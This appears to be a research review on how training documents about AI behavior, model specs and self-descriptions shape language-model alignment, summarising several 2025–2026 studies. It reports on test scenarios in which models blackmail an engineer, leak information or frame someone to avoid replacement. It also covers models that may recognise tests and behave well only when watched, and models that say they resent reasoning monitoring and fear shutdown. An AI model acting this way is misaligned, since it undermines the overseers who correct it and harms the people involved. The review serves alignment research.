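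Training on documents about misaligned AI tests Turner's hypothesis directly, and the effect depended on when the model saw them. When the documents were spread throughout training, the rate of misaligned answers rose by six points on the main questions and didn't change on the held-out questions. After post-training, that model gave fewer misaligned answers than the baseline. When the documents came late in training, both rates rose sharply and stayed above the baseline after post-training. This supports AI Futures Project's point about prominence, because ordinary web text about AI is spread throughout pretraining, and documents spread that way had the weakest effect.

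The filtered model is the best evidence that ordinary web text has an effect, but it isn't conclusive. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a lot of technical writing about machine learning, so the model lost more than stories of bad AI. After post-training, the filtered model's advantage on the main questions shrank from 14 points to 4. The team also had the resources for only one training run per version. The published error margins cover changes in prompt wording, but not differences that might appear if the training were repeated.

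The baseline's score of 45% may partly reflect the lack of any clear expectation about AI systems, so it should not be read as an expectation that they will misbehave almost half the time. The team asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that chose at random, or always picked the first option, would score 50%. The baseline favored one answer position more strongly than any of the team's other models did. Scores of 1% or 74% are too far from 50% to explain this way.

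### How close the documents were to the test

For each of the 2,671 main questions, Tice and colleagues generated roughly 2,800 documents about AI systems in similar situations that chose the aligned action, and a similar number about systems that chose the misaligned one. A model trained on these documents has in effect been trained on the answers to the questions. In one question, the model must choose whether to design its successor to be faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own values.

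Even the held-out questions are fairly similar to the others, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets and they concern the same kinds of danger. Tice's team acknowledges that the documents may have worked so well mainly because they resembled the test.

Results from less similar documents support this suspicion. The team tried adding out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and stories about a virtuous being with an unfamiliar name. Both did much worse than the targeted documents. One reason may be that much of fiction is plot and scenery. Models this small may also be unable to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a dangerous choice. AI Futures Project's remark that developers could simply give an AI a million stories of good AI systems now looks too hopeful.

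The targeted documents also had little effect on general personality. The base models differed very little on a test of the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. Those trained on aligned documents scored lower than the baseline for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most such differences.

The scores are also unremarkable for a model of this size. OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, chose the misaligned option 15% of the time without being trained on any of these documents, compared with 13% for the best of Tice's models trained on unfiltered text. The comparison is rough because OLMo 3 trained on far more data and also had reinforcement learning, but it shows that a developer can reach a similar score by other means.

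### OpenAI's test on a larger model

Korbak, Raymond and colleagues at OpenAI used documents from the same collection to train copies of a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about aligned AI and a second on the same amount about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through post-training that rewarded correct answers in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The team left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents.

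On Tice's multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked as expected. The model trained on the aligned documents chose the aligned option most often, and the model trained on the misaligned documents chose it least often. The gaps between the models were smaller than in Tice's experiment, and smaller still on the held-out questions. All three models chose the aligned option far more often than Tice's models had.

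The team then used seven chat-based tests. These included real ChatGPT requests, selected because they tended to draw out deception, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail a person who was about to replace it. The two sets of documents led to similar scores on five tests. The model with aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, while the one with misaligned documents did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. On every test, both models scored at least as well as the one with no extra documents.

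The models acted as agents in the remaining tests, which included coding problems impossible to solve without cheating. Here too the documents made no consistent difference, and the three models' average scores were about the same.

Accounts of treacherous AI did not make this model worse in chat, as they should have if models simply came to behave as the documents describe. The team suggests that documents of either kind might make AI misconduct more salient, so that the model notices when a situation involves it. This explanation fits the chat results better than self-fulfilling misalignment does, but the team did not test it.

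A related suggestion is that a model familiar with bad conduct learns good conduct more efficiently from reinforcement learning. Tice's team offers a similar explanation for its oddest result, in which a model that read about misaligned AI throughout pretraining then became better behaved than the baseline. The team cites earlier work in which toxic pretraining text made undesirable behavior easier to remove later. The explanation is less convincing for OpenAI's model, because its reinforcement learning rewarded solutions to mathematics and coding problems, not good conduct. However, most of the model's chat scores improved during that training.

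A less welcome possibility is that the model learned from the documents to recognize tests. Many of them describe AI systems under observation, and a model that detects a likely test might behave well only during the test. OpenAI's team raises this possibility and leaves it for future work. If it is true, Tice's good results would also be harder to trust, since a question about betraying one's developers is an obvious test.

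The team also wonders whether 340 million tokens were too few. They were enough to change answers to the multiple-choice questions, so any explanation based on too little data has to account for why that change didn't spread to other situations. Adding the documents earlier, during pretraining, is another untested option for a model of this kind.

### Later results

According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the evidence on whether the effects last through post-training is mixed. In one result it surveys, documents about a developer's constitution (a written account of the values its model should have) improved behavior on agentic tests that the documents did not cover, and the improvement could last through reinforcement learning. Another team found that such documents helped in several settings, but less when the model had to resist active pressure. A third found that documents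 can influence what a model learns from later training, although the result was sensitive to details of the setup.

OpenAI's negative result may therefore apply mainly to the kind of document it used, fictional scenarios in which an AI picks one of two actions. A model trained on documents that give reasons for behavior might apply what it learns to more situations.

### The assistant as one character among many

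*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a general explanation for why descriptions would affect behavior. To predict stories, speeches and forum posts, a base model has to learn how many different people and characters think and act, including fictional AI systems. When it writes as an AI assistant, it draws on what it has learned about such characters.

In the formal statement of *The persona selection model*, pretraining gives the model a range of hypotheses about the assistant character, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example then acts as evidence, so hypotheses that predicted the assistant's reply gain weight and the others lose it. The prompt can shift the weights of these hypotheses again during a conversation.

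A description supplies the same kind of evidence more directly. Marks and colleagues explain the Pangolin experiment this way, and they also recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data.

In one example, a model drew on fiction. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, ending with "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Claude's post-training is unlikely to have rewarded such a goal. The result is evidence about where the model gets a goal for a treacherous AI character. It doesn't show that Claude has a secret goal, because the prompt had already stated that there was one.

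Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs, goals and values to the assistant character, but riskier to attribute them to the model that writes the character. If a model learns from documents that Claude wants reward, the model has gained something like a belief about Claude, and the character Claude has gained something like a desire. A Humean could accept this description of the character and still ask what moves the model to write Claude's lines in keeping with the belief.

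Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the account explains. They discuss one view in which the model has its own goals and plays the assistant only when doing so serves them. In the opposite view, the model is like a neutral simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it.

### New characters or changed conduct

Marks and colleagues state their account in words. In symbols, it comes to roughly this:

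P(act | prompt) = Σ_c P(c | prompt) · P(act | c)

The sum runs over every character c that the model might be writing. P(c | prompt) is the weight of that character given the prompt, and P(act | c) is the probability that the character would perform the act. When the prompt is something like "You are an AI assistant" and the acts are aligned and misaligned choices, the left side is the alignment prior.

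Suppose that a base model gives equal weight to two AI characters, one of which picks the misaligned option 85% of the time and the other 5%. The overall rate is then

0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.45

Now suppose that documents about aligned AI cut the weight of the first character to 5%. Neither character has changed its conduct, but the rate falls to

0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.09

These are the 45% and 9% that Tice and colleagues measured, but the match is not evidence for the account, because the numbers in this illustration are chosen to produce it. Changed conduct within a character would fit equally well. If the weights stay equal and the first character's rate drops from 85% to 13%, the total is again 9%:

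0.50 × 0.13 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.09

The rest of Tice's data helps somewhat in choosing between the two explanations. A shift of weight toward a worse character should affect every question on which the characters differ, whether or not the documents covered it. Rates on the main and held-out questions did rise by similar amounts when the documents about misaligned AI came late in training. But only the main questions changed when the same kind of documents ran throughout pretraining, as if the model had learned what AI systems do in those particular situations. OpenAI's results also look more like a narrow change in behavior, although its post-training might have reversed a shift toward a worse character.

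Training a model to write insecure code can make it express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain this by saying that the training makes the model give more weight to malicious characters. If documents about aligned AI had already left those characters with little weight, the documents should have offered some protection against the effect, but Tice's team found none. This counts only modestly against the explanation, because strong enough evidence can overcome any starting weight.

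Asking two questions in the same conversation would better test whether the documents changed the weight on each character or how the characters behave. If the model is writing one character throughout, a misaligned first answer is evidence about which character it is. In the illustration where the documents changed the weights, a misaligned first answer raises the bad character's weight from 5% to 47%, and the chance of a second misaligned answer is 43%. In the illustration where they changed the characters' behavior, that chance is 11%. Tice asked each question on its own, so the published rates cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

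## Documents that explain an assistant's values

The stories in OpenAI's test hardly changed how its model behaved in realistic settings. Li and colleagues instead trained a model on documents that discuss a Model Spec and the reasons for the behavior it prescribes, then on demonstrations of that behavior. They call the method model spec midtraining.

The team added the documents because a set of demonstrations is usually consistent with several lessons, so a model can reproduce every example correctly and still learn one its developer did not intend.

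### One set of cheese preferences, two values

If an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie in its training examples, that could reflect a general preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or a taste in cheese with no wider significance. Li's team wrote one Model Spec that attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to pro-American values. They midtrained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one of the specs, then finetuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

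The copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas the conversations did not cover, such as art, transportation and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the finetuning was identical, the difference must have come from the documents.

The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations. Copies trained on the documents and on following instructions in general, but not on examples about cheese, showed the intended values less often on new questions. So training on cheese strengthened preferences about transportation and politics, presumably because the documents had linked the cheese preferences to a value, and strengthening the preferences strengthened the value too.

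### An email agent that faces replacement

Li's team next tried the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something unethical to preserve itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email and discovers that it may be replaced. It can then try to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger.

The Model Spec for this experiment explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why an AI should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single exchanges with a user, so they didn't include the email tools or the hidden opportunity for misconduct. The team used two open models from Alibaba that had already been post-trained.

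| Training added by Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% misaligned | 54% misaligned |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The demonstrations with reasoning follow the first stage of deliberative alignment, an existing method that trains models to reason about a safety specification before they answer. Documents alone reduced misconduct much less than documents and demonstrations together. The team says demonstrations alone also did much less than the two together. This is clearly true for Qwen2.5 but less so for Qwen3, where demonstrations with reasoning already removed most of the misconduct.

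The benefit of the documents also depended on how many demonstrations followed. After training on 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen3 needed only about a tenth as many demonstrations with reasoning to match a model trained on demonstrations alone. With 80,000 demonstrations with reasoning, however, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents, so the test can't show whether they still helped.

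de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, checked how well the improvement lasts. They took the Qwen3 models that Li's team had released and trained them further on ordinary instructions unrelated to the spec. At its worst point, the model trained on demonstrations alone had lost 88% of its improvement, while the model that had also trained on documents had lost 39%. These figures come from one training run per model. The original training had also lowered Qwen3's scores on a test of difficult science questions, apparently because another model, Claude, had written the demonstrations. Mixing in replies that Qwen3 had written itself restored most of the loss and kept misalignment low.

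### Rules with and without explanations

Developers disagree about whether a spec should rely on explicit rules or on explanations that help a model judge new cases. Li's team compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many narrower rules so that it was as long as the second.

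Both longer specs reduced misalignment, so some of the benefit probably came from extra detail of any kind. The explanations did better on one narrower measure, how often a model reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the more specific rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

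A result from de la Fuente and Conmy suggests that when adding an explanation to training data improves a model's behavior, the improvement may not come from what the explanation says. They trained a small model to put its final answer in a box, using only mathematics questions. The model then boxed 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When every training reply also included a sentence saying that the model always boxes its answers, the rate rose to 94.5%. But a sentence saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems raised it to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why.

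### Teaching Claude its constitution

In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They argue that when a model had tools and faced a dramatic dilemma, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters in dramatic stories.

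The team therefore tried to change those expectations with documents. Training on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution significantly reduced misconduct, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A larger mixture of stories and documents discussing the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. After this document training, the team finetuned the model only on general chat transcripts, not on examples of resisting blackmail.

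Some of the stories describe how an AI character sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team doesn't know whether the psychological content is necessary or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI systems would work. Tice and colleagues had little success with novels rewritten to include a good AI, but their models were small and the novels were not written to explain an AI's decisions.

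To test whether the effect would last, Kutasov's team put several versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. The versions trained on constitution documents kept their advantage on tests of misconduct and on questions about the constitution. The test was fairly favorable because the reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behavior. The team does not claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

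### Documents compared with chat data

A developer could also teach a model its constitution through conversations in which the assistant answers questions about it. Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats by turning each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with a lightly reworded version of the document. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values, where the chat format had the advantage of resembling the test.

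The team hypothesizes that pretraining has already taught the model to absorb facts from documents, whereas chat data mostly teaches it how to use those facts. A model trained on a conversation in which the assistant describes its constitution could learn that the description is true, or that the assistant tends to invent answers on the subject. The team says it doesn't fully understand the result.

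Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which the team takes as a sign that the models had done more than memorize it. But larger sets of documents improved both recall and behavior, so the correlation doesn't show that knowing the constitution made the models blackmail less.

Some of the documents described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, some described how Claude tends to behave, and others described what Claude prefers to do. All three kinds produced better recall than chat data did. Comparing how they affect behavior would help show whether a belief about what it does is enough to change a model's behavior, or whether the description must also give the model something to want.

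### Demonstrations that include moral reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues also report results with demonstrations, which are separate from the fall from 65% to 19%. These results come from Claude Sonnet 4 after its post-training was complete, and they average the rates of three kinds of misconduct: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The model's average started at 22%.

The team first finetuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resists a temptation much like those in the tests. The misconduct rate fell only to 15%. The team then generated new transcripts with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. In these transcripts, the assistant still resisted the temptation but reasoned more about its ethics and values. Training on the best set of them reduced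 the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

The model improved as much with 3 million tokens of a different kind of conversation as it had with 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the tests. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, and the assistant never has to resist a temptation of its own. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a last step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution more closely, the misconduct rate was 19%.

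These conversations demonstrate how to give good advice, but a model could copy that advice without itself refusing to blackmail anyone. For the behavior being tested, the conversations are closer to descriptions, because they explain which actions are wrong and why, and the model has to apply the explanation to its own actions.

### The attempt with Gemini

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind combined the two approaches on Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a short list of desirable traits, generated blog posts, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini has them, and then finetuned the model on chats that demonstrate the traits. Most of the chats gave advice about difficult situations.

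The tests looked quite different. In one, the model played a therapist while another model, playing a client, tried to get it to endorse delusions. In others, the model had an incentive to break rules, faced a threatened loss of autonomy, or talked with an auditor that tried to provoke it over five turns. The chat finetuning improved the results of every test, by amounts the team calls mild to significant. Midtraining improved the results of most tests, often adding to the gain from chat finetuning.

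Midtraining was much better than chat finetuning at teaching the model what the traits were. When asked to name important values, the midtrained models listed more of the right ones. Early versions could name the values but did not yet reliably show the traits in conversation.

For many weeks, the team also got no benefit from midtraining, which often badly damaged the model's general abilities. Starting from a pretrained model, before any chat training, seemed to help, as did replacing the list of traits with a fuller account of how to weigh them and when not to act on them. The team did not test these changes separately.

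Its chat data had a related problem. Some examples were meant to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, but the model learned to ask for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?" If every example contains a situation that calls for a trait, a model can learn to show that trait all the time.

### Motivating conduct or interpreting examples

In the cheese experiment, the documents seem to have determined what the model learned from its examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* examines this in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a Charter, which ranks crews by rules that never mention cost. Another describes clerks who maximize profit by picking the cheapest crew. The team then finetuned models on 8,192 assignments where both motives lead to the same crew, and tested them on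 assignments where the motives lead to different crews.

The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the Charter's crew and the cheapest crew. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Documents | Before finetuning on assignments | After finetuning on ambiguous assignments |
|---|---|---|
| About the Charter | 33% Charter, 14% cheapest | 90% Charter, 7% cheapest |
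| About profit | 19% Charter, 30% cheapest | 5% Charter, 92% cheapest |
| Unrelated text | 16% Charter, 7% cheapest | 37% Charter, 55% cheapest |

Before finetuning, the model with Charter documents and the model with unrelated text both favored the Charter's crew over the cheapest one by a little more than two to one. The Charter documents clearly affected that preference only after finetuning on the ambiguous examples. The comparison is rough because many of the early answers were unreadable. The profit documents did shift the model's choices before finetuning, so documents alone could have some effect.

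Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. Applied to the clerks, their idea gives

P(Charter | examples) / P(profit | examples) = [P(Charter) / P(profit)] × [P(examples | Charter) / P(examples | profit)]

The first fraction on the right is the model's odds between the two motives after training on the documents. If both motives predict the examples equally well, the last fraction is 1, and which motive the model learns depends only on the documents.

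Examples that fit only one motive change the result quickly. When the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments with ones that favored the cheapest crew, the model trained on Charter documents chose the Charter's crew only 13% of the time. The team presents this as evidence that midtraining is fragile, since 2% of the examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. But those 164 were the only examples that distinguished between the motives, and they all favored profit. Suppose the documents had made the Charter motive nine times as likely as the profit motive, and each contrary example was twice as likely under the profit motive as under the Charter motive. Four such examples would have changed the odds from 9 to 1 in favor of the Charter to 16 to 9 against it.

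Developers still have reason to worry, because real training data will contain some examples that conflict with the spec. The reverse experiment had a less dramatic result. With 2% of examples favoring the Charter, the model given profit documents chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and the Charter's crew 38%. The profit documents still had a considerable effect, since the model given unrelated text chose the Charter's crew 77% of the time after the same finetuning.

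The documents also had less effect when they themselves contained fewer examples. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, the usual Charter documents, many of which work through a particular assignment, raised the rate of choosing the Charter's crew from 22% to 65% after ambiguous finetuning. Documents that only discussed the practice raised it to 37%.

The effect was even smaller after reinforcement learning on the ambiguous assignments. A model trained first on the Charter documents chose the Charter's crew only 8 percentage points more often than a model given the same reinforcement learning without them, and both usually chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. The team can't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

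Kutasov and colleagues report a fall in blackmail that is the best evidence that descriptions can do more than shape how a model interprets examples, because the finetuning that followed their documents was so general. But the chat transcripts used in that finetuning showed a polite, helpful assistant, and the documents may have influenced what sort of character the model took that assistant to be. The team hoped that a detailed picture of Claude would let finetuning on a few of its characteristics bring out the rest. Tice and colleagues avoided this complication by testing base models and found large effects, but their documents came close to giving the answers to the test.

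None of these teams discusses the Humean theory of motivation, so applying it to their results goes beyond what they claim. The theory can easily accommodate documents that interpret demonstrations, because the demonstrations give the model something like a desire and the documents give it a belief about what the desire is for. Such a belief can extend an existing preference to new choices. For example, someone who notices that she always buys cream cheese instead of Brie might read that people like her care about value for money, and start choosing cheaper trains too.

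Humeans have a harder time explaining how documents can change a model's behavior without demonstrating the relevant behavior. But Anthropic's stories also describe what their characters care about and why, so they may have given the model a new desire and not only a belief about how AI systems behave.

### Why OpenAI's test may have found so little

OpenAI's experiment differed from the more successful ones in several ways at once.

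| | OpenAI | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Fictional choices between two actions | Discussion of a spec and its reasons | Discussion of a constitution, and stories |
| Amount | About 340 million tokens | 41 million tokens | Over 300 million tokens in the largest set |
| Next stage of training | Reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks | Demonstrations of the spec | General chat, followed in some runs by reinforcement learning for harmlessness |

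The amount of text is the least likely explanation, since Li's team used much less. The kind of document is a more likely one. So is the subject, since OpenAI's documents are about AI systems in general, while many of Anthropic's are about Claude by name.

If documents work mainly by shaping how a model interprets later examples, the training that followed may matter most. OpenAI left out safety training, so its model had few examples of good conduct to interpret in light of the documents. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks might also have weakened whatever the model had learned from the documents, as it did with the clerks. Finally, the models in the other two projects misbehaved more than half the time before they trained on the documents, so they had plenty of room to improve.

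Nobody has isolated any of these differences. One way to start would be to give OpenAI's model documents that explain an assistant's values and leave the rest of its training unchanged. Another would be to keep the original stories and follow them with demonstrations of good conduct.

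## What models say about themselves and what they then do

The documents in the midtraining experiments mostly describe AI systems from the outside. A model can also describe itself, for example by telling a user that it likes risk. Some researchers train a model to behave in a certain way and then ask it to describe itself. Others train it to describe itself in a certain way and then check whether its behavior changes. Only the second approach can test whether a self-description produces the behavior it describes, but the results are harder to interpret when models can correctly report their own training.

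### Models that describe what they learned to do

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, finetuned models on examples of risky economic choices or of code with security flaws. As in Wang's risk experiment, the examples did not label the behavior. When later asked about itself, the model trained on flawed code could answer, "The code I write is insecure." The team calls this behavioral self-awareness, the ability to describe a learned behavior with no examples of it in the prompt. This experiment is the reverse of the Pangolin experiment because the model is trained on demonstrations of a behavior and then describes it.

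In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests on open models. In the risk task, a model might learn to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. In some questions, the team told the model that finetuning had changed how it chose between lotteries and asked what the change was. A third task used a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get someone to say a secret word without saying it first. Afterwards, the team asked the model which word it wanted the user to say.

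The table shows how often the answers correctly described the trained behavior. The first two columns of results compare a large LoRA add-on with a minimal one, and the last shows the effect of a single steering vector.

| Trained behavior | Large add-on, all layers | Minimal add-on, one layer | One steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
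| Make Me Say, "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions. A vector from the risk task produced the "insecure" answer to questions about code only about 20% of the time. Finetuning therefore doesn't seem to have improved a general ability of the models to examine themselves. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that each model may have adopted a persona specific to its task.

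The game is the task most relevant to the Humean theory because the model seems to report an aim, not only a habit. But "ring" could be the most likely choice from a list of ten words even if the model doesn't represent it as a goal, because conversations that lead up to the word probably contain a lot of talk about jewelry and weddings.

Models seem to know some things about themselves that an outside observer could not learn. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behavior.

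### Self-reports after retraining

If self-descriptions track behavior, they should change again when a developer reverses the training. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They finetuned the models on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, both of which cause emergent misalignment. They then finetuned the same models on correct answers or secure code.

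The team measured harmfulness by giving the models 320 provocative prompts and scoring the worst of ten replies to each. The models also rated themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful. In one version, they gave their rating by answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one of the traits. The table gives averages over the three model sizes, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

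| Training | Harmfulness of replies | Harmful intentions stated | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, including the originals, self-ratings and harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking models about themselves could help developers monitor them. But much of the correlation may come from the large difference between the misaligned models and the rest.

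With correct trivia, retraining reduced the models' average rating of their own harmfulness by 77%, but reduced their actual harmfulness by only 39%. The largest model became nearly harmless, with a score of 0.18, so the two smaller ones must have averaged about 0.56. These smaller models had mostly stopped calling themselves harmful while still giving harmful replies. Their self-reports would have misled a developer checking whether the retraining had worked.

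The team also acknowledges that a misaligned model may have learned to call itself misaligned as just another behavior, without examining itself. A stock villain does harm and boasts of being evil, so a model that has learned to write like one would do both.

### A common cause of report and conduct

The same internal change could affect both what a model says about itself and what it does, so even a perfect correlation between the two would not show that the statements influence the behavior. The steering vectors are good evidence that one change can affect both, because a vector trained only on risky choices also makes the model describe itself as risk-seeking.

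A small example shows how misleading the correlation could be. Suppose that half of a group of models have an internal state S, something like a taste for risk. Models with S gamble 90% of the time and say they like risk 90% of the time. For models without S, both figures are 10%. Suppose also that what a model says has no effect on whether it gambles. Then

P(gambles | says it likes risk) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

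P(gambles | says it doesn't) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The self-report predicts gambling very well but does not cause it. If an experimenter inserted "I like risk" into every model's reply, half of all choices would still be gambles.

Finetuning models to say "I like risk" tests the effect of that statement less cleanly than inserting the words into their context. Training adjusts whatever makes the statement more likely, which could include an underlying tendency to take risks. The models might then gamble more because training had strengthened that tendency, even if the statement itself had no effect. A change in behavior after such training is therefore evidence that training on self-descriptions can change behavior, but not that the model acted on what it said or believed about itself.

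### Training models to talk about themselves

Training a model on sentences like "I would hate to be shut down" directly teaches it only to talk about its feelings. Any change in its other behavior, such as resisting shutdown, has to come from generalization.

Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *The Consciousness Cluster*, finetuned models on text containing claims to be conscious. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) summarizes the results. Among other preferences that the training text did not mention, the models said they disliked having their reasoning monitored and wanted persistent memory and more autonomy. They also expressed sadness about shutdown and claimed to deserve moral consideration. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in the open models Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

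These are roughly the preferences that conscious machines have in fiction, so the result fits the idea that training on a few statements can select a whole character. In this summary, though, the new preferences appear only in what the models say, and the models remained "cooperative and helpful" on practical tasks. Such statements are weaker evidence of a desire than, for example, an attempt to evade monitoring would be. But the models' cooperation doesn't rule out such a desire, because a model might have it and give it little weight.

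Ishikawa and colleagues looked for changes in other behavior. They trained five small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 90 questions such as "Do you fear death?" The original version of each model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that expressed feelings and self-awareness most strongly. As a control, the team trained matching copies with the reward reversed, which made them deny having feelings. Comparing the two versions helps separate the effect of the self-descriptions from the general damage that extra training can do.

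The two groups of models scored similarly on standard tests of reasoning, truthfulness and bias. The models that claimed feelings scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower on a test of truthfulness, but they were slightly more likely to give the correct answer when a user had offered an opinion.

Some training questions were about resistance to change, including whether the model feels resistant when someone denies its opinion. These questions may have taught the models to describe themselves as stubborn, but none of the models was clearly more likely than its counterpart to stand by its answers when challenged. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the Llama model trained to express feelings changed its answer about 3 points more often than its counterpart. The Gemma model did so about 1.6 points more often, although its results varied a lot between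 training runs. The three Qwen models showed no clear difference. None of the tests measured whether the models would act to avoid being shut down.

### Harmless facts and a whole character

In another experiment, first-person statements had a much larger effect. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned a model on 90 biographical details that match Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each detail was harmless and did not identify him by itself. The model still adopted Hitler as its persona and gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

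The details did not demonstrate that misalignment, so the model must have learned it from its pretraining data, which contains a great deal about Hitler's views and conduct. This may explain why the effect was much larger than in Ishikawa's experiment. Pretraining data contains little about how a small language model with a fear of death would respond when someone challenges its answer to a trivia question.

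Some of a biography's effect on a model may not depend on whose biography it is. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested this with 15 historical personas. The researchers put questions and answers with biographical details in the prompt, then used the model's internal activations to estimate how far it favored positions the person had held. The score was 0.88 with the right person's details, 0.67 (about three-quarters as high) with details from the other personas, and 0.33 with neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica. The experiment measured something closer to belief than to behavior, and the details were in the prompt, so it doesn't show how much of the finetuned model's behavior can be explained the same way.

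### Personality questionnaires and behavior

Telling a model what personality to have can change how it describes itself without changing its behavior much. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models questionnaires about the Big Five traits and self-regulation, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. One task measures risk-taking by having a model decide how many cards to turn over when some carry penalties. Another measures sycophancy by having the model answer a moral dilemma, then showing it the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion.

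Only about 24% of the links between a trait a model reported and its behavior on a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was higher for the largest models, at 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, although only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance.

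The team also used prompts to give the models an agreeable persona, then tried to predict from the results whether a model had received one. In a typical analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 52 (a log-odds coefficient of 3.95), with other reported traits held equal. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03). Personas with high self-regulation likewise changed self-reports but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

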